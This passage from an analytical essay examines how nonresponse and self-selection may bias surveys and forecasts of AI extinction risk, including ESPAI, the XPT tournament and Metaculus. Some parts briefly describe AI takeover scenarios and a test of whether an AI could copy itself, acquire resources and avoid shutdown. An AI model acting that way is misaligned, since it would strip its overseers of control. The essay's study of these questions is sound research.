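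Looking only at respondents who have thought little about the social effects of AI does not rule out weaker kinds of selection. A researcher who has never considered those effects might still find a survey about AI's future appealing or silly, and that reaction could correlate with a higher or lower estimate of extinction risk. Restricting the sample also does not add back the people who refused to take part. A sceptic who thought hard about AI risk, decided it was nonsense and deleted the email is missing from both samples.

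### How many sceptics would have to be missing

The population median would fall below 5% if fewer than half of all the researchers would have given at least 5%. Let q be the share of nonrespondents who would have done so. With 15% responding, the break-even point is where

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × q = 50%

The population median is at least 5% only if at least half of the population would answer 5% or more. Respondents who gave such an answer make up 8.7% of the population, so nonrespondents who would have done so must make up another 41.3%. Since nonrespondents are 85% of the population, that is 41.3 / 0.85 = 48.6% of them. If the true share is smaller, the population median is lower than the published one. This threshold is only 9.4 percentage points below the 58% of respondents who answered 5% or more.

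The difference needed looks even smaller when expressed as response rates. At the break-even point, 17.4% of the researchers who would say 5% or more answered the survey, compared with 12.6% of the others. The more worried group would have been about 1.4 times as likely to answer, far less than the threefold difference that the forum commenter found implausible. With the invented shares from the gender example, men were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as women, a difference that can arise without anyone campaigning for a cause. Completion rates and demographic comparisons could not be relied on to reveal a difference of this size between opinion groups.

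Crossing the break-even point would only lower the median to the next common answer below 5%, perhaps 3% or 2%. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero, so for the population median to be zero, researchers who put the probability above zero would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to respond as those who put it at zero.

Selection could also have made the published figure too low. In the sample, 38% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. If 52% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the population median would be at least 10%. For that to happen, researchers with estimates below 10% would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to respond as the others. Researchers from Asia and from industry were underrepresented among respondents, which shows that nonrespondents aren't all of one kind.

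### What a small correlation does to a large sample

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that expresses the error through the correlation between responding and the answer:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population. ρ is the correlation between each person's answer and a variable that equals 1 if they respond and 0 if they do not. It is zero when respondents and nonrespondents have the same mean answer.

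This is the earlier formula, bias = m × (R − Q), in another form. Because one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1, the correlation simplifies to

ρ = (R − Q) × √(f × (1 − f)) / σ

Solving this for R − Q and multiplying by m, which equals 1 − f, gives Meng's version.

For the 2023 ESPAI, f is 0.15, so the square root is about 2.38. For a share near one half, such as the share giving at least 5%, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 50, or about 6 points, and the true share is 52% rather than the sample's 58%. Response rates of 16.7% among the more worried researchers and 13.1% among the others would be enough to produce this error.

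The formula also shows how little a large sample helps. A random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting this equal to Meng's error and solving for n gives

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With f = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05, n is about 70, so the 2,778 replies would estimate that share about as accurately as 70 replies from a random sample. If the 2,778 replies had been a random sample, the typical error would have been about 1 percentage point.

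The break-even case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, which is too weak to notice on a graph of individual answers. Such a correlation distorts a mean less if most answers are close together. With an illustrative standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 would add 1.8 points to the mean estimate of the risk, which was 9%.

The formula is useful for calculating how small the correlation must be for a sample of thousands to be as reliable as its size suggests. It can't provide the actual correlation, which nobody knows.

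### Researchers who refuse on principle

Some nonrespondents have explained why they declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 survey's questions and chose not to take part. He thought many of them reflected the outlook of people who fear extinction, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. He also thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming headline.

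This sceptic was motivated to participate. Another critic in the article, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also took part, so his answers are in the data. He regretted it because the survey raised human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, another of the critics, is chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She ignored the invitation, but only because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work.

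Mitchell suspected that surveys like this favour junior researchers, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. The ESPAI data partly support her, since highly cited researchers were less likely to respond. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so a shortage of senior respondents should not have changed those estimates much. Mitchell also complained that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, a gap in the sampling frame that would have remained even if every invited researcher had responded.

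Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics had also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk a priority. AI Impacts answers that it has easily found money for this work and so has little reason to please any funder. It adds that spending $100,000 on payments to reduce nonresponse bias would make little sense if it were trying to create that bias. These are reasonable answers to the charge of deliberate bias, but they matter less for nonresponse, because a researcher who distrusts the survey will not respond whether or not the distrust is fair.

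There is almost no evidence on how many people refuse surveys to prevent consequences they expect from the research. In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to quickly explain their decision, and twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of them gave this kind of reason, among others. They worried that the research would help campaigns to slow AI down, or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

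AI Impacts takes this to suggest that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions, though it thinks the true figure is lower, and says the effect on the results would be small. The break-even calculation partly supports this. If 10% of nonrespondents were such refusers, all of whom would have given less than 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, 53% of the population would give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. It would fall below 5% if refusers made up more than about 16% of nonrespondents, which is slightly less than two out of twelve (17%).

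That coincidence is weak evidence because so few people used the link. The reasons they gave are also hard to interpret because, as AI Impacts points out, someone who said they lacked time might have made time if they had been more worried about AI.

### Pursuing people who did not answer

The obvious remedy for nonresponse is to go back to some of the nonrespondents and persuade them to answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this after polling four groups in 2012–13. They had feared that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or the idea confused, would not respond, so their letter to the most-cited AI researchers asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from anyone who found the exercise futile. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, still refused, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased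 questionnaire".

Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the most-cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from the conference gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was 55 years later than that group's median but 9 years earlier than its mean. The two from the most-cited list put it about 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom were cautious about the numbers, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected human-level AI to arrive later.

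Three answers could hardly show whether nonrespondents would have given different dates, and the comparison didn't cover whether they saw less danger. A more serious problem is that people who answer only after a personal email may resemble the original respondents more than they resemble nonrespondents such as Dreyfus. A follow-up is informative only if most of the people contacted reply, and here 11% did.

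The poll's answers on risk are more revealing. They come from a question about the long-run impact of human-level AI, assuming that it will exist:

| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29% | 8% |
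| Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

Groups that responded more readily also saw more danger. The two most responsive groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey. Interest in the subject could have raised both response rates and estimates of danger, but the groups also differed in outlook before they were invited, and four data points are too few to separate these explanations.

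The table does show the effect on the pooled result. The mean for all respondents was 18%, but weighting the four groups by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12%. About a third of the published figure therefore came from differences in response rates between the groups. This calculation does not adjust for selection within each group.

### A larger survey with a lower response

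A more recent survey appears to contradict ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed a random 99,516 of the 165,226 people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It offered no payment and sent two reminders. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only about 3% of respondents gave answers that concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

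*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, presents the finding that 3% of respondents named extinction as their greatest worry as a sign that researchers are not much concerned about it. But a person's greatest worry is a poor guide to the probability they give to something else. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is certain that AI will flood elections with lies could sensibly name the lies. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The answers to the two surveys can both be accurate, so the 3% does not show that ESPAI over-recruited worried researchers.

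The coding also matters because the UCL team had separate categories for alignment and control (4%) and for human disempowerment (1%), which both overlap with what ESPAI asked about. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the total for all three could be from 4% to about 8%.

The survey's reported response rate varies with which respondents are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started. AI Impacts gives 4%, which counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed after removing incomplete surveys and those without recorded consent. The number of people who finished was 5.3% of the number of emails sent, compared with 13.2% for the 2023 ESPAI.

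The UCL survey's lower response rate, which AI Impacts counts against it, does not necessarily mean a larger error. With f at 4.3% and the correlation still at 0.05, Meng's formula gives an error of 12 points for a share near one half, which would make the 4,260 answers about as accurate as a random sample of 18. But the correlation may not stay the same as the response rate falls. If people holding some opinion were 1.3 times as likely as others to answer in both surveys, the correlation would be weaker in the survey with the lower response rate, and the two errors would be equal.

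The stronger criticism is that the UCL team reports no comparison between respondents and nonrespondents. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions probably answered more often. These researchers might already have cared about the social effects of AI, just as AI Impacts' name might appeal to people who worry about extinction. Nobody has published the data needed to check.

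### A survey with a median of 2%

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a closer comparison because its 2,652 invitees had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that supplied the 2022 ESPAI sample. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of them took part, or 20%, compared with 17% for the 2022 ESPAI. The median probability respondents gave to an outcome labeled "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% for the same label in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds.

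Zhang's respondents also selected themselves, so there is no reason to think their 2% is closer to the profession's true median than ESPAI's 5%. Opinion may have dipped and recovered between 2016 and 2022, or other differences between the two questionnaires may have affected the answers. But a modest selection effect would produce a difference of about this size, because it would take few extra sceptics to move ESPAI's median to a lower round number. If 2% were closer to the truth, it would still be about five times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, though the researchers were asked about a broader outcome with no deadline.

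## Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median estimate of 0.38% for AI extinction risk, the lowest of the widely quoted estimates. AI experts in the same tournament gave a median of 3%, about eight times as high. Both groups answered the same question over the same months, so neither wording nor timing can explain the gap. It could come from chance, selection or a real disagreement about the evidence.

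### How the tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, many people were then quoting the estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, from a table in his book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group of experts would say, and whether people with a record of accurate forecasting would agree with the experts.

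Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because they reward people after events prove them right, and no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) therefore combined forecasting with persuasion by requiring participants to argue for their forecasts.

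From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the tournament. They all forecast the main dangers, including AI and nuclear war, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost, and could answer the rest if they wished. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

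Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then joined teams with other superforecasters, while experts joined teams with experts from every field, and participants revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for a second debate and another revision. In the fourth and last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than 5 million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results.

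The organisers paid participants for accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher the closer the prediction came. There is some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-run questions.

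Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but it does not correct for selection effects, because participants were predicting the forecasts of whoever had joined. If the experts in the tournament were unusually worried, a participant would score higher by predicting their high risk estimates.

### How people joined and left

To find experts, the institute contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently reviewed the applicants' publications and work histories, with a third to resolve disagreements, and the institute offered places to those with the most expertise. The 80 experts were 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 "general" experts who study long-run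 risks to humanity.

The institute recruited superforecasters from people whom Tetlock's earlier research had already identified as accurate, so they qualified before anyone asked them about AI extinction risk. Experts had to belong to an organisation the institute contacted, or notice an advertisement, and then want to spend months discussing existential risk. Screening out applicants who knew too little could not make up for the experts who never applied. There was also no sampling frame for the experts, so nobody can calculate a response rate like the ESPAI's 15%.

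In the tournament, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results who cited the full report. One participant recalled in the same discussion that everything took longer than expected. A single forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes, and teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another participant said they stayed because of the commitment, a belief in the value of forecasting, and the money.

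People who left after making their forecasts still count towards the medians, so their departure probably did more damage to the debate.

### The medians and their precision

Experts in fields other than AI gave a median estimate of 2% for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. General existential risk specialists gave the highest median, 4.75%. The medians of all three expert groups were at least five times that of the superforecasters.

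A 95% confidence interval for a median shows how far the median might move by chance if researchers drew a new sample in the same way. For 29 answers ranked from lowest to highest, the interval runs roughly from the 9th to the 21st. For 88 answers, it runs from about the 35th to the 54th. The interval is narrow if the answers near the middle are close together, even if those at the extremes differ enormously. People also tend to give round numbers, which makes it narrower still.

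The published intervals for human extinction from all causes are narrow. The upper end is about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain experts and experts in other fields, and five times for the general specialists. If the intervals for AI alone had the same proportions, the top of the superforecasters' interval would be at most 0.76% and the bottom of the AI experts' would be at least 1%. The two intervals would not overlap, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

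These intervals do not account for selection, because they are calculated as if the 29 AI experts were a random draw from a larger population of AI experts, and the institute did not recruit them at random. The intervals also leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. A narrow interval around 3% means that the group's median is well determined, but every member could still be very unsure.

Reported participant counts differ. Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters. She probably swapped the two numbers, because the numbers of experts in each field add up to 80. Clancy rounds the combined total to 170, and Karger, speaking from memory, mentioned about 100 superforecasters. Counts for particular forecasts are smaller because some participants didn't answer every question. Of the 32 AI experts, 30 answered the question about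 AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one about extinction.

At one point in his interview, Karger mistakenly gives the AI extinction forecasts as about 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those figures are the medians for extinction from all causes.

### Did recruitment favour worried experts?

The expert group had close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has made AI risk a priority. About 42% of experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to have spent over 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk (44%, compared with 11% of superforecasters).

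Meetup attendance is stronger evidence of selection than working hours. The institute was looking for experts in existential risks, who naturally spend time on them, but nobody needs to go to a meetup to understand AI or nuclear weapons. The size of the bias depends on both how many of the experts attended meetups and how far their forecasts differed from those of the other experts. Reweighting the sample by attendance is one way to estimate the bias.

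Selection could have happened when people chose AI as a field, or when the institute recruited experts of every kind. Experts in other fields had not built their careers on AI, but their median forecast of 2% was still about five times the superforecasters' median. The AI experts' median was only one and a half times that of the experts in other fields. If selection explains most of the gap between experts and superforecasters, it probably worked through the recruitment of people interested in existential risk generally. The 4.75% forecast from general existential risk specialists is consistent with this, though they may also have thought about the subject more than anyone else.

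Nuclear experts also gave a higher estimate than superforecasters for the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, at 0.55% compared with 0.074%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between experts and superforecasters as much more pronounced for AI. The difference is larger in percentage points, at 2.6 for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear war, but the ratios of expert to superforecaster estimates are nearly the same, at 7.9 and 7.4. Much of the disagreement between the groups may therefore have little to do with AI.

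Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so experts don't give higher numbers for everything. Karger takes this as evidence against experts simply being worse at handling small probabilities, which seems right. Forecasters can use records of past impacts, so a person's general outlook has less effect on the forecast. For human-made dangers, people who gave higher numbers for AI also tended to give higher numbers for nuclear weapons and disease. A general sense that the world is fragile could produce that pattern, and could also lead someone to apply for a tournament about extinction.

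The commenter who cited the dropout rates suggests that the tournament may have selected for experts who are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because joining a long forecasting tournament is an odd use of time for an expert, though normal for a superforecaster. Those ideas include the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposes giving participants a personality test, and recruiting academics from unrelated fields to see whether they also give high estimates.

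The AI experts who stayed for the closing survey had a lower median forecast than the full group. If experts who were less open to unusual ideas were more likely to leave, those who stayed should have been more worried, not less. However, only 8 of the 29 had left, which is too few to refute the theory.

Some readers had the opposite complaint, that participants knew too little about the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants, perhaps including AI experts who worked on things like robot arms, had hardly met these arguments before. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. As with the ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, it is unclear whether knowledge led to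 worry or the reverse. A sample with more knowledge of AI safety would probably have given a higher median either way, but that would be a reason to trust the median more only if knowledge led to worry.

### What superforecasters were good at

The superforecasters were also a selected group, drawn initially from volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83% of the volunteers in that project were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. The kind of question on which the superforecasters earned their title probably matters more than these characteristics. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants in an online competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

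Success on such questions is little evidence that someone can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% one. Under squared-distance scoring, where lower is better, if a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.38% scores 0.0038², or 0.000014, and one who gave it 3% scores 0.03², or 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001. If an election goes as expected, someone who gave the winner a 70% chance scores 0.09 and someone who gave 60% scores 0.16, a difference of 0.07, which is about 80 times as large. A tournament made up mostly of questions like the election one therefore hardly tests skill with small risks. Karger says that most research on forecasting has used questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

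Because most things change little within a year, expecting little change may also help forecasters on short-term questions but mislead them over longer periods. In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did, although the groups were about equally accurate over all the questions resolved so far. Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock in which experts, on some kinds of question, beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies even over 25 years. Those experts were still much less accurate over 25 years than over two.

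One commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety had both done well in Alexander's recent forecasting contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that this was a tiny sample and that membership of the same community could explain the pattern.

Reciprocal scores support the lower estimates, because the people in both groups who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) had a median AI extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts (5 people) had a median of 0.24%, lower than the median for all superforecasters.

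Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Something similar could apply to the five experts, since people who share the superforecasters' outlook will guess their answers more easily. So the scores do not show that the lower forecasts are more accurate.

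### Disagreement about the evidence

Participants disagreed more about how AI would affect the world than about how quickly it would improve. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. Both groups thought AI would write bestselling novels well before the end of the century. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2–3% chance.

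In their written arguments, less worried participants expected regulators to keep dangerous systems away from critical functions. They also doubted that an AI could kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. More worried participants answered that an AI would have many possible weapons and might need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand control to AI because it would be so much more efficient.

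The closing survey shows how much of the gap depends on timing. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms the world just as much, would exist by 2070. These are the medians of those who answered:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction risk by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
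| Human extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Human extinction by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

When both groups assume the same technology and forecast a century further ahead, the ratio between their forecasts falls from about nine to just over two. The comparison is rough because the conditional questions did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, and only 21 to 23 AI experts answered. Still, if the expert group simply consisted of people who multiply every risk by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed about the same.

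This does not rule out selection. Someone who expects dangerous AI within decades has more reason to work on preventing it than someone who expects it in 200 years. Selection can then explain why such people are among the experts, even if their views on timing explain why their risk forecasts are higher. So the group's median may not represent AI experts in general, even if participants sincerely disagree.

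The groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the closing survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks.

### Why debate changed so few minds

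Participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since learning that other thoughtful people disagree should usually change one's estimate. They suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

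Karger and colleagues found that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated others' long-run forecasts of AI risk. The first finding is ambiguous evidence, because anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is very powerful would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. The overestimate is harder to explain that way, but it would be natural for people who mostly discuss AI risk with others who share their views.

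Peter McCluskey, one of the participants, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent advances were hype. He said he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". Belonging to a like-minded community may have made him less persuasive.

Other participants blamed the format. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another felt no connection with a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third thought strong team identities had made people stubborn and dropouts had contributed too. With half the experts gone, many superforecasters would have had fewer opponents to argue with.

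The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the tournament's report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used the AI model Claude to compare the report with the journal article. Claude's comparison suggested that some changes may have followed the evaluators' comments, but that the article had not adopted several larger suggestions, including more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators could be wrong. More statistical inference would help show which differences are due to chance in groups as small as 29, but it would not correct for who applied.

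### A follow-up with people chosen because they disagreed

The XPT's groups may have failed to converge because they had barely engaged with each other. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction risk below 1% and had argued well for their forecasts. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then by searching more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

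Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most also questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

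Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger adds that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Their conclusion is convincing for these 22 people, but the sceptics had already been through the XPT and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone its arguments had moved above 1% was therefore ineligible. Selecting people who had already resisted persuasion made the study more likely to find that persuasion fails.

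The participants also looked for questions that would settle part of the dispute by 2030. They and the staff came up with about 250. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it was. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should reduce the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

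The sceptics' forecasts help to explain why the expected change was so small. Karger says they gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate if there were no such finding, x, then has to satisfy

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

which gives x ≈ 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected, with 99% confidence, to hardly move at all, and even the alarming result would raise their estimate by less than one point. Most of the expected narrowing has to come from concerned participants becoming less worried if years pass without the finding.

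The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

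Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. People's estimates may therefore depend partly on their peers' views, which would strengthen any selection effect in a sample drawn from one community.

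### Why the follow-up cannot give an average

The adversarial collaboration resembles a case-control study in medicine, in which researchers recruit people with and without a disease and compare their histories. Such a study can identify likely causes with few participants because both groups are well represented, but it can't be used to estimate how common the disease is, because the researchers chose how many patients to include.

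In this project, Rosenberg and colleagues chose how many concerned participants to include. By the end, the mean forecast was 23.8% among the concerned participants and 0.46% among the sceptics. With 11 people in each group, the overall mean is about 12%. If there had been 2 concerned participants and 20 sceptics, with the same group means, it would have been about 2.6%. The overall median is no better, because it depends on only two forecasts. The highest sceptic finished at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 forecasts is 2.2%. The other 20 forecasts could have been very different without changing it, as long as no sceptic went above 2% and no concerned participant went below 2.4%.

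The size of the gap is also artificial, since the recruiters looked for people whose forecasts were below 1% or above 10%. The participants' reasons for disagreeing are more informative, but they also depend on how people entered the study. The institute found many of the concerned participants through one foundation and its contacts, so their trust in long theoretical arguments might be typical of that network but less common among other people who worry about AI.

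## Judging estimates from groups that people choose to join

The XPT had no sampling frame for its experts, but its organisers decided whom to admit and asked every participant the main questions. On a forecasting website, people choose whether to join and which questions to answer. There is no invitation list, so a response rate can't be calculated. The bias formula, m × (R − Q), can't be applied either, because it requires the share of the target population that did not respond, and a website's users are not a sample of any particular population.

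### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters compete for points rather than betting money, and can write questions as well as answer them. In October 2025, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) had about 1,800 forecasters, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) had 76, and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) had 142. The table also includes three questions about global catastrophes, which the site lists as related to questions such as *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022).

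| Metaculus question | Forecast, October 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | About 1,800 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 142 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 33% | 413 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 |
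| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it kills at least 95% of people | 26% | 299 |

The Metaculus forecast for AI alone is higher than the forecast for all causes together. The gap may be tiny, because the site rounds to whole percentages, so 1.4% and 1.5% would appear as 1% and 2%. A catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors would also count for the AI question but not for the extinction question. But different people answered the two questions, and lbiii's question belongs to a series on AI risk, which probably attracts people already interested in the subject. Each forecast therefore reflects the views of the people who chose to answer that question, rather than those of Metaculus users as a whole.

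Multiplying the last three forecasts (0.33 × 0.27 × 0.26) gives about a 2.3% chance of an AI catastrophe this century that kills at least 95% of people, close to the direct forecast of 2%. The agreement is partly luck, because each of the three forecasts comes from a different crowd. At an earlier date, the same series implied a 12% chance of losing at least 95% of humanity to any cause, while the forecast on jzima's question was 0.3%.

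Points are also a poor incentive for forecasting human extinction, because nobody would be left to lose points for having called it unlikely. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but cares only about points would score best by entering the lowest number the site allows. Some users have joked about doing this. Probably few actually do, but they all push the forecast downwards.

A member of Samotsvety (2022), a small team of successful forecasters, gave another reason for putting little weight on Metaculus when he published the team's AI forecasts. He thought the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI.

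### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 14 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 14% likely should buy, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should sell. Their trading moves the price towards a figure that people can read as a probability. This works only if traders can expect to be paid when they are right.

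Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on a play currency called mana. In June 2026, Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed his market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. Yes wins only if humanity is wiped out, so nobody who buys it could enjoy the winnings. Someone who buys No pays 86 cents for a share worth $1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who could earn 3% a year elsewhere would pay at most 11 cents for that share, even if they were certain humanity would survive.

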